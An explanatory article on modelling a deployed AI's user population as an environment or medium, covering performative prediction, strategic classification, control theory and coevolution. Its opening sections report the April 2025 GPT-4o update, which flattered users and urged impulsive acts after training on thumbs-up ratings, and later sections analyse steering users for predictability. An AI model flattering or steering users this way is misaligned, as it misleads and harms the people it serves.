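# Whether a population of users can be treated as an environment or medium that a deployed AI system acts upon

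## What it means to treat users as an environment

A deployed AI system is one used by people outside its developer, the company or group that trains, updates and deploys it. Its user population is everyone who uses it or whom it reaches, described together, for instance by a distribution of opinions or habits. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). What users click, write and complain about shapes later versions of a system, so researchers in several fields have begun to model the user population as a single thing that the system acts on, which some call an environment and others a medium.

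Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to an updated version of GPT-4o, which changed the chatbot's tone for everyone. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

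Feedback from earlier users was part of the cause. OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train the model, and people sometimes favour agreeable answers. A small group of users who tried the update before launch liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched it.

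One could say that the chatbot had acted on half a billion separate people, each in a private conversation. One could also say that it had acted on a single population, whose clicks had helped to produce the new tone and whose reactions helped to end it. A sceptic would reply that a company had changed a product and that the chatbot had not acted on anything.

### Agent, environment and state

*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and counts a thermostat as one. The thermostat's observation is the air temperature, and its action is switching the heater on or off. Everything outside the thermostat is its environment, including the air, the walls, the weather and even the heater. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning (the training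 of systems by reward), counts anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent.

The state of the environment is harder to define, because it has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A reading of 18 degrees is not enough, since a room with warm walls and a room with cold walls can both be at 18 degrees and then reach different temperatures. If s is a true state, the function p(s′, r | s, a) fully describes the environment's behaviour. It gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r, regardless of what happened earlier.

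In a single conversation, a chatbot's observations are the user's messages and its actions are its replies. The environment is the user and whatever the user is dealing with. Most of the environment's state is hidden, since it includes what the user believes, wants and feels.

The same vocabulary fits the whole deployment if we move the boundary between agent and environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explicitly allows the boundary to be drawn in different places for different purposes, and a time step to be any stage of decision-making. At this scale, the action is releasing a new version, the observations are ratings, usage figures and complaints, and the environment is the user population. A time step lasts weeks or months. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

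But the agent has changed too. A training process and the staff who ran it, rather than GPT-4o itself, observed the population and chose the model's successor, and in April 2025 those staff overrode their own testers. Much of the disagreement about whether "the system" acts on its users comes from switching between two agents, the model in a conversation and the organisation that keeps replacing it.

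### How a medium differs

A medium carries effects from one thing to another. The contrast with environment comes from the engineering of multi-agent systems, in which many programs work together. *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems* (Weyns, Omicini and Odell, 2006) distinguishes an environment that is simply the external world from one that agents use to coordinate. In a classic example modeled on ants, a program leaves a digital pheromone, a mark that spreads, grows as other programs add to it, and evaporates over time. Programs find their way by these marks, which are useful because they carry information from one program to another.

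A user is part of an AI system's environment when the system affects them, and also a medium when they pass that effect on. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's flattering advice is part of its environment. If they then post the chatbot's phrases on a forum, where strangers read them and a later model trains on them, they are also a medium.

The Sydney persona shows how far a deployed system's effects might spread. Sydney was the codename of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its system prompt leaked to the public. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 texts from 12 language models, collected to trace the persona from one model to another. The texts come from models given the original prompt, models given no persona, and models given a different prompt meant to make them recall Sydney from their training data. The last condition depends on the persona having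 survived in public text, which people had to write, copy or at least leave in place.

### The loop and its channels

In this loop, the system's outputs change what some users do, think or write. The users leave signals that the developer uses to change the system. The changed system produces new outputs, and the loop repeats.

Evidence that an AI system changes its users does not show that they change it in return. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models the two effects separately. In its simplest model, every author uses one chatbot whose style never changes, and author i's style p_i moves by the rule p_i(t+1) = (1 − α_i) p_i(t) + α_i A_i(t), where A_i depends on the chatbot's style and α_i sets how far the author moves in each period. Only in the further versions does the authors' writing also update the chatbot, whether they all share one or each have a personal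 one.

In the April 2025 case, by contrast, OpenAI documents in some detail how users influenced the model, but gives no measurement of whether those few days changed the half a billion people using it.

A feedback loop can form even when people's behaviour does not change. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. A program sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime, the officers find more crime there because they are present, and their reports go back into the program. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical record.

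A feedback channel is a route by which what users do changes the system's later behaviour. The main ones are these:

- Developers turn users' ratings into a reward signal for training.
- In an A/B test, a developer gives a candidate version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage before deciding on a launch.
- Developers can train later versions on users' conversations, one of three routes that Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, expected to tighten the loop.
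- A memory feature keeps what one user has told the chatbot and alters later replies to that user.
- Complaints and cancelled subscriptions reach the developer's staff, as in March 2026, when OpenAI toned down the therapeutic manner that users had mocked on Reddit, a change covered in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026).
- People choose which AI-assisted drafts to publish, and some of that text later trains new models, the process at the centre of *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026).
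- Reports about how people use AI enter the training data as well, and the experiments in *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of users affect how far a model trusts and cooperates with others.

Some changes in a model don't come through any of these. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often over several generations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to high rewards that the company had unknowingly given while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. To a user, this would have looked much like the April episode, since the model's manner changed for everybody, but OpenAI identified its own reward setting as the cause.

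### Coevolution as a research programme

This kind of loop existed before chatbots. Pedreschi and colleagues define human-AI coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, and they propose it as a field of study between AI and complexity science. They focus mainly on recommenders, which they define broadly as any system that suggests items or content, including assistants. They find the loop in social media, online retail, navigation, and text and image generation.

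They acknowledge that technology and society have always shaped each other, and that librarians and television advertisements steered people's choices long before recommenders did. They argue that the influence of recommenders is new because five changes have happened together: recommenders are now everywhere on online platforms, persuade better because they draw on personal data, leave a record of both what they suggest and what users choose, retrain quickly with little human oversight, and connect enormous numbers of people and products.

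The loop can have different effects at different levels. Pedreschi and colleagues separate effects on individuals, on items such as posts or products, on the model, and on the whole system. A shop that recommends what similar customers bought may widen the range of things each person buys while narrowing the range bought across all customers, because everyone's new purchases come from the same popular products. A population-level model records only the narrowing.

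The programme has so far produced more models than measurements. Its founders say this is because the available data typically show what users chose at one moment but not what the platform had recommended to them just before, and because outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still calls the resulting dynamics hard to describe, anticipate and control.

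### Four separate questions

The phrase "users are an environment" combines four claims, and one can accept some of them without the others. In 2017 navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through the small streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Pedreschi and colleagues use this case as an example of an unintended outcome, but it also helps distinguish the four claims.

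A population can be written down as one system with a state. For drivers, that state might be the travel time on each road. For chatbot users, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, represent the cognitive capacity of all humans as a single number, H. It changes at the rate a(1 − u) − buH + r_H, where u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, r_H is outside help such as education, and a and b are constants. Two similar equations track data quality and model capability. Past a critical value of u, all three settle into a poorer and less diverse condition. Wu and colleagues say that they have not validated the system quantitatively, so whether H corresponds to anything remains open. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, instead give each user a separate state.

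*Does the state respond lawfully to the model?* The response is lawful if the same release, applied to the same state, would produce the same distribution of results, even if no single result is certain. Dean and colleagues offer a toy example in which a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then gains the quality of the latest video, while watch time equals quality times attention span. If quality has long stood at q, attention settles at 2q and watch time at 2q². If quality then doubles, watch time immediately doubles to 4q² and rises to 8q² as attention catches up. A developer who assumed that viewers don't change would predict a rise of 2q², a third of the eventual rise of 6q². The coefficients were invented to build intuition, and nobody has comparable ones for chatbot users.

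*Is anything acting on the population in a goal-directed way?* In Leonia, each app was designed to shorten individual trips, and none was designed to cause a jam. Steering means choosing outputs because of how they will change users, as opposed to fitting outputs to users as they are. A system can influence users without steering them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth, with people restoring some AI systems after failures and neglecting others. In this model, behaviour that benefits humans can spread among the AI systems or die out without any intention on their part. *Agents Situated in Environments* treats purpose as a modelling assumption, so a dog may count as purposive when it sniffs for drugs and as part of the environment otherwise. That rule is sensible for modelling,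 but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a chatbot flatters its users.

Calling users an environment is fairly innocent in itself, since, as Weyns and colleagues note, it is common to count everything outside an individual agent as its environment, including other agents. Whether it is right to treat people this way depends on what their reactions are used for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the human judgements used to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These judgements may extend the designers' own, serve as evidence about some fact, or carry authority because the annotators represent the public and have some right to decide. Treating users as an environment fits the evidence role best, because the developer may then correct or discard a thumbs-up like an instrument reading. OpenAI took this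 position after the April episode when it wrote that interpreting feedback correctly was its own responsibility. If users' feedback carried authority, as votes do, discounting it would need a different defence.

### Four views

Work on performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they predict, treats the population as an environment whose distribution of behaviour changes in response to each model. Dean and colleagues credit this framework to Perdomo and colleagues. Hardt and colleagues and others who study strategic classification treat users as agents who change what they show a system to get the decision they want, and who may also organise. Kulveit and colleagues treat users and the text they publish as a medium that carries a model's influence into the world and potentially back to its successors. They take this idea from active inference, a theory of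 how living things perceive and act. There is also an objection that no single system acts on the population at all. It draws on Bender and colleagues' description of language models as "stochastic parrots", with no intent behind their words, and on the fact that many firms, governments and users share in deciding what any model does.

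## The view that the population is an environment

Researchers who model a population as an environment don't need a theory of what each user wants. They ask how, and by how much, the data change when the model changes. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of work on people who adapt to algorithms, this is the main difference between performative prediction and other approaches, which start from each person's utility function. Performative prediction assumes instead that people's data change smoothly with the model.

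The approach also fits what developers already do. They release a model, collect new data, retrain and release again, often without knowing why the data changed. Much of the appeal of the environment view comes from a proof that, under certain conditions, this routine converges to a stable model.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what it described. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), sets this argument beside two replies from 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), is about prices, while Herbert Simon's reply is about elections, where a published poll can draw voters to the front-runner or the underdog.

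Both replies use the same mathematics. Let P be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, and R(P) the share the candidate then wins. Suppose R(P) = 0.3 + 0.5P. A forecast of 50% is wrong because it produces 55%, but a forecast of 60% produces 60%. Such a fixed point exists for any R without jumps. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so the curve R(P) starts on or above the line where outcome equals forecast, ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere.

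Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a forecaster would have to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, doubts even the existence result, finding that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

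Retraining removes the need to know R. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 50%, sees a result of 55%, and then publishes each result as the forecast for the next election, the forecasts will move from 55% to 57.5% and 58.75%, approaching 60%.

### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field of the same name and brought this idea into machine learning. In its notation, θ is a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z is one person's data, such as their income and whether they repaid a loan. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of z across the population once a model with parameters θ is in use. If a bank charges someone more interest because it predicts they will default, the higher rate makes default more likely, and D(θ) includes the extra defaults.

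The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one person. Perdomo and colleagues then define three terms:

- The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the population that results from its own deployment: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).
- A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on data from D(θ_PS). Retraining on those data returns the same model.
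- A model θ_PO is *performatively optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest of all, with each model judged on the population that it would itself produce.

A developer can check stability by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to check, because doing so involves comparing populations that no one has yet produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers. The data that a developer sees at a stable point never give the developer a reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

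The framework can include users who have goals. For example, loan applicants may adjust their finances to get a better score from a bank's model. Perdomo and colleagues construct D(θ) by taking each applicant's original data, working out which change would benefit the applicant most after subtracting its cost, and recording the altered data. The map then already accounts for the applicants' aims, so the bank can work with the map alone.

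### Why retraining settles down

Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ). Repeated retraining is then the rule θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t). Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if ε < γ/β. The symbols have these meanings:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the population reacts. If two models are a distance d apart, their populations differ by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
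- β, the smoothness, limits how much a change in the data can alter the gradient of the loss, which is the push that training gives to the parameters.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A large γ means a steep valley with one clear bottom.

To see why the condition works, consider two models at distance d. Their populations differ by at most εd, so the gradients computed from those populations differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, a gradient change of that size moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore leaves the two models at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings them closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to the same unique point from any starting model. After k rounds, a model's distance from that point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times its initial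 distance.

Every part of the condition is necessary. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss, which has no curvature, in which retraining flips between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weakly the population reacts. They also describe a population that has no stable point because it does the opposite of what the model predicts. The outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. Drivers would behave in roughly this way if they all abandoned a road as soon as an app predicted that it would be clogged.

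They also proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. So if a population reacts weakly, a developer who only keeps retraining will end up with a model close to the optimal one.

### Fitting people and steering them

A small invented example shows how stability and optimality can differ. Each morning, a language-learning app forecasts that every user will practise for θ minutes that day. Higher forecasts encourage people to practise more, but some far more than others, so practice time has an average of 10 + 0.5θ minutes and a variance of 4 + 2θ. The developer scores the forecast by squared error, (y − θ)², where y is a user's actual practice time. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the average, so PR(θ) = 4 + 2θ + (10 − 0.5θ)².

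For squared error, the average is the best forecast on any fixed set of data, so each retraining moves θ to the latest average. Starting from θ = 0, the forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) note in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* that β and γ both equal 2 for squared error, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Here ε is at most about 0.71, provided that the distribution only shifts and stretches, so the theorem covers this case.

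| Forecast θ | Average practice | Variance | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| 10 | 15 | 24 | 25 | 49 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 34 | 6.25 | 40.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 39 | 1.56 | 40.56 |
| 20 (stable) | 20 | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| 16 (optimal) | 18 | 36 | 4 | 40 |

A forecast of 20 minutes is right on average, but the squared error is lowest at 16, which the developer knows is two minutes too low. The bias adds 4 to the squared error, but the variance falls by 8 because a lower forecast keeps people more alike, so the developer gains by making users more predictable.

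Retraining passes close to the optimum and then moves away from it. The forecast of 15 has a risk of 40.25, and every later release has a higher risk, although each is the best possible fit to the data just collected. If the developer started from 16, retraining would move the forecast back towards 20, first to 18 and then to 19.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of reducing risk. If φ is the model now in use and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D, then

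PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term, called learning, measures how well the new model fits people as they are. The bracket, called steering, measures what the developer gains or loses because the new model changes people. In a move from 20 to 16, the first term is 60, far worse than the current 44, and the bracket is −20. A developer who tested 16 on existing data would reject it. To choose it, they would have to predict how users will change, or try it on users and wait for them to change.

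The bracket is +45 in the first retraining, from 0 to 10, even though nobody was trying to change anything, so its value does not show what anyone intended. Deliberate steering begins only when the developer takes the bracket into account. Whether that is good for users depends on the loss. The app's loss is squared error, which does not include how much Spanish users learn, and they practise for 18 minutes instead of 20.

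Steering can also push a forecast towards the extremes. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias shifts towards the model's prediction. With one choice of constants, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The overconfident forecast scores better because it makes the coin less random.

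Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is a general problem. When forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes, even under scoring rules that otherwise reward honesty. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can design rules whose best forecast is arbitrarily close to a fixed point, as long as the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that no such rules exist for more than two outcomes.

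### Populations that remember

In the basic framework, a population's reaction to a model does not depend on the models released before it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the population therefore has no state, which makes the problem a very simple kind of Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The assumption that earlier models have no effect is implausible for people who have spent two years getting used to a chatbot.

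Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map with a transition map, d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t), in which the new distribution depends on both the old one and the model. If the developer keeps the same model and the population reacts weakly enough, the population settles into a distribution that depends only on that model. They define an equilibrium as a model and a distribution such that the model leaves the distribution unchanged and no other model does better on it.

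In one of their examples, only a fixed share of the population's behaviour updates in each round. If that share is one half in the language app, retraining from 0 gives 10, 12.5 and 14.4 instead of 10, 15 and 17.5. Retraining still ends at 20, but a developer who measured the response after a single round would see practice rise by a quarter of a minute for every extra minute of forecast, half the true effect, and would expect retraining to stop at about 13.3.

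Memory can also prevent convergence. Brown and colleagues construct a case with squared error in which the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the last outcome and θ is the model's parameter. Retraining converges only if ε is below one half, whereas the theorem for the case without memory guarantees convergence for any ε below 1. Each change in the model affects outcomes twice, once directly and once through the outcome that people carry over from the previous round.

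One remedy is to keep a model unchanged until the population has settled, then retrain it. Brown and colleagues found that this delay is not necessary for convergence and usually slows it down. The delay can still help when news of the rules reaches people at different speeds, so that one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. Waiting for everyone to catch up then takes about as many releases as constant retraining, but far fewer rounds of training.

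### Regulating the total

Control engineers reached a similar view by designing thermostats, power grids and other feedback systems. *On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (2017) contrasts the usual task of controlling one machine with running city services, where what matters is the combined effect of many people's actions. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) extends this to AI systems. At step k, the system sends a signal π(k), such as a credit score or a suggestion. User i, who has a private state x_i, responds with an action y_i(k), which is random because people may ignore the signal. The system may see only the total, y(k) = y_1(k) + … + y_N(k), or a filtered version of it, and uses this in later retraining.

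A controller has a target for the population's total behaviour, so its purpose is to change what people do. An electricity company that wants to cut peak demand, for example, does not care which households run their washing machines at night. Zhou and colleagues add that it is often better if people do not act alike, since supplies are strained when everyone wants them at once.

A total can be on target while individuals fare very differently. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (2018) examines controllers with integral action, which add up past errors and keep adjusting until no error remains. Such a controller can regulate the total and still destroy ergodicity, the property that each person's long-run average settles at a value that does not depend on where the system started. Without ergodicity, two identical households could receive different shares of electricity forever because of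 conditions on the first day. *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing* (2020) warns that some agents may monopolise the resource. But it also cites a theorem that, for a class of linear systems, the loop always approaches the same long-run pattern if the controller and the filter are both stable.

Zhou and colleagues use this to separate two kinds of fairness. Suppose a lender gives a $50,000 credit limit to everyone who has never defaulted. This policy treats people equally in each decision, but a group with lower incomes may default more often and gradually lose access to credit. Setting each limit at three times a person's salary treats people unequally, but it may allow that group to repay, build a credit history and do as well as others in the long run. The lender has to follow individuals or groups to see the difference, because the total alone would not show it.

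The closed-loop model also assumes that users do not communicate with one another, except in response to the system's broadcasts. This assumption fits electricity customers better than chatbot users, who post their conversations online. Network models of opinion do not make it.

### Learning from people while changing them

A developer usually learns about a population from a sample, such as early users or one region. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a developer can learn from a sample when the model changes the sample, the population or both. It proves upper bounds on how far a trained model can fall short of the best one available.

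In ordinary statistics, such a bound shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but here it contains an extra term that depends on m/n, where n is the size of the sample and m is the largest number of people in it who change in any one round. If a fixed share of people react, the bound never reaches zero, however many people the developer adds. Retraining on the same reacting sample makes the bound worse. The extra term grows exponentially with the number of rounds if ε(1 + L) is above 1, grows in proportion to the number of rounds if it equals 1, and stays limited if it is below 1. L measures how strongly the trained model responds to its data.

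In the worst case, the sample and the population react in opposite ways. Rodemann and colleagues imagine a navigation app that its developer tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The San Francisco drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, so it looks excellent in the test. Drivers elsewhere then do the opposite of what it predicts. Early users also liked the April 2025 ChatGPT update more than the public did, though perhaps not because the update had changed either group.

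They advise using the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest bound. The later samples are still useful because they show how many people react, which lets the developer estimate how far the population will move.

To illustrate the size of the effect, Rodemann and colleagues took German labour records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, about 3%. The resulting upper bound on the gap between the model's error in training and its error on the whole population was 0.3, of which sampling accounted for 0.01 and people's reactions for 0.29. A model that gave every jobseeker even odds would have a loss of 0.69 on the same scale, so the bound is loose, and the real gap may be far smaller. The records did not include any predictions that caseworkers had made, so the changes are only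 a proxy for reactions to a model. In a further simulation, they assigned between 1% and 50% of jobseekers to training that always worked, and the bound became looser as more people got help.

They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The trade-off applies to what a developer can guarantee, so an influential model may still predict well. In the language app, for example, influence makes people easier to predict.

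### How well the assumptions hold

The distribution map implies that a model would have the same effect whenever the developer released it, but populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital whose patients are getting older while its triage software alters which patients arrive and when. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of change in one framework, replaces the fixed stable point with one that moves, and identifies when retraining can keep up with it.

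Retraining can keep pace with a trend and still lag behind it. If average practice in the language app rose by one minute per round for outside reasons, the stable forecast would rise by two minutes per round, because the app amplifies the trend. The retrained forecasts would eventually rise just as fast, but they would remain two minutes too low.

The convergence proof also assumes that the developer sees how the whole population responds. But a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can distort the process and undermine its guarantee of convergence. Chatbot developers have a similar gap in their data, since people who stop using a product stop rating it.

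A developer can retrain using only the latest data, but to steer toward the optimum it has to know the map well enough to predict what would happen under models it has not released. This may be easy if the response has a simple form. For example, a developer who knew that the language app's average and variance both followed straight lines could calculate the optimum of 16 from the first two releases.

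Without such knowledge, the developer has to proceed by trial and error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search method whose total excess loss over T releases grows at most roughly as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters. With one parameter, this bound is T^(2/3), and the average loss per release improves steadily. With a thousand, it is almost T, so hardly any improvement is guaranteed. A chatbot that gets only a handful of major updates a year provides few releases for such a search.

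Past data may not help either. Suppose the language app gave each learner a personal forecast based on last month's practice. Keen learners would see high forecasts and practise a lot, but nobody could tell whether the forecasts had any effect, because no keen learner would have seen a low one. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that the effect of predictions cannot in general be identified from data gathered under a deterministic model. They find that it can be identified when the predictions contain some randomness, when they take only a few distinct values, or when the deployed model is more complex than the real relationship between features and outcomes. In each case the developer needs a record of what it predicted for whom, the kind that Pedreschi and colleagues found missing from most platform data.

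The assumption that fits modern AI worst is that the distance between two values of θ is meaningful. ε compares a change in the population with a change in θ. In the language app, θ is a number of minutes that users read on a screen, but in a neural network it may be billions of weights that no user sees. Two networks can have very different weights and identical outputs, for instance if one is a copy of the other with its internal units reordered. The loss is also not convex in the weights, so the theorem's condition on γ fails.

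*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by making the population depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this removes the need for convexity in the parameters but requires a stronger assumption about how the population responds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results on retraining language models that are similar to the earlier ones on stability. For a chatbot, though, the output is text, and someone has to decide which changes in text count as small. A slightly warmer tone might barely change a measure based on word choice but still matter a great deal to a lonely user. ε could be small on one scale and large on another, so a developer would have to choose a scale and measure the response before it could tell whether the theorem applies.

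## The view that users are agents who respond and organise

A distribution map describes how a population reacts to a model but not why. Game theorists explain the reaction by treating the population as a set of players who know something about the system, want something from it, and choose what to show it. A player who learns something new about the system may respond differently to the same output, and players who talk to one another may act together in ways that none of them would alone.

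### Gaming a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children from homes with many books tend to succeed, so the number of books looks like a good predictor. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school counts them can buy books that nobody reads.

The formal version is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that marks each input +1 for accept or −1 for reject. Contestant sees the rule and may change their input from x to y at a cost c(x, y), for a payoff of f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from −1 to +1 raises f by 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury succeeds when its decision about the altered input matches the correct label of the original.

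Suppose each book costs 0.04, so that a rejected family will buy up to 49 books to get in. Suppose the children who do well are exactly those whose families owned at least 101 books before anyone knew the rule. If the school sets its cut-off at 101, families with as few as 52 books will buy enough to get in. If it sets the cut-off at 150, a family with 101 books will buy 49 more and get in, while a family with 100 would need 50, which isn't worth the money. The school then admits exactly the children who do well, although many of the book counts are inflated.

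A school that understands how families will respond can set the cut-off at 150 immediately, but retraining alone would not lead it there. Suppose that equally many families own each number of books, that the school later sees how every applicant did, and that it changes its cut-off only when the latest results show a better one. Starting from 101, it finds that most families with exactly 101 books bought some to get there, so it moves to 102. The buyers follow, and the cut-off keeps rising until it reaches 125. It stays there because half the families at the cut-off are ones the school wants, and the school still admits families who began with as few as 76 books.

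The problem gets worse if a few families, say one in fifty, never buy books to meet the cut-off. A school with a cut-off of 125 will then notice that it has rejected some good pupils with 101 to 124 books, so it will go back to 101, and the cut-off will start rising again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a general result of this kind by Jagadeesan and colleagues, that retraining can reach a stable point when everyone games the rule, but no stable point exists once a fixed share of people does not.

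The cut-off of 150 also forces every deserving family with fewer books to buy more to be recognised, a cost that Jury's score leaves out. Researchers call this the social burden of a rule. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a firm that assumes perfectly rational users will choose a rule with a heavier burden than it would under a broad class of other assumptions.

In practice, Jury has only labelled examples and a rough idea of the cost of changing an input. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues give a fast learning method for cases in which this cost is the difference between a value for the new input and a value for the old one, as with books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard to find, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed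 only slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

### Users who learn

The families in this example know the rule and respond at once, so their behaviour is strategic but regular. Real users find out gradually how a system behaves, and this breaks an assumption that reinforcement learning usually makes. The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes an environment only if the same action in the same state always has the same chances of each result. Let b be a user's reaction, and let π_t(b | s, a) be the probability of that reaction at time t. Leaving out the reward, the system faces

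p_t(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_t(b | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where P covers everything that follows from the reaction. When users learn, π_t changes and p_t changes with it, even if the rest of the world stays the same. Such an environment is called non-stationary.

A chatbot that begins every reply by praising the question might flatter new users, then annoy them after a few weeks, once they notice that every question gets the same praise. A developer who relied on ratings from the first month would then misjudge how users react in the third.

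One can restore a fixed law by including in the state what users have learned. But what they have learned includes beliefs about the system, which is also changing as it learns from them. Each side is then trying to predict a learner whose behaviour depends on that side's own behaviour.

### Giving each user a state

Dean and colleagues propose to model users one at a time. Their *formal interaction models* give user i an internal state x_i, such as an attention span or a set of tastes, and two functions:

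- The state update, x_i(t+1) = f_i(x_i(t), u_i(t), w_i(t)), determines how the system's output u_i changes the user. The term w_i covers outside influences.
- The measurement equation, y_i(t) = g_i(x_i(t), u_i(t), w_i(t)), determines what the user visibly does.

The AI system has its own pair of functions. Its outputs are the users' inputs, and the users' combined behaviour forms its next input. Dean and colleagues contrast this model with population-level approaches, which they say include performative prediction and the frameworks of reinforcement learning and control theory.

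In the watch-time example, the state is attention span x, which updates as x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + q, where q is video quality. The measurement equation gives watch time as y(t) = q·x(t). Adding a second viewer shows why individual states can matter. Suppose a service shows viewers A and B videos of quality 1, and A starts with an attention span of 4 and B with 0.

| Step | A's attention | B's attention | A's watch time | B's watch time | Average watch time |
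|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

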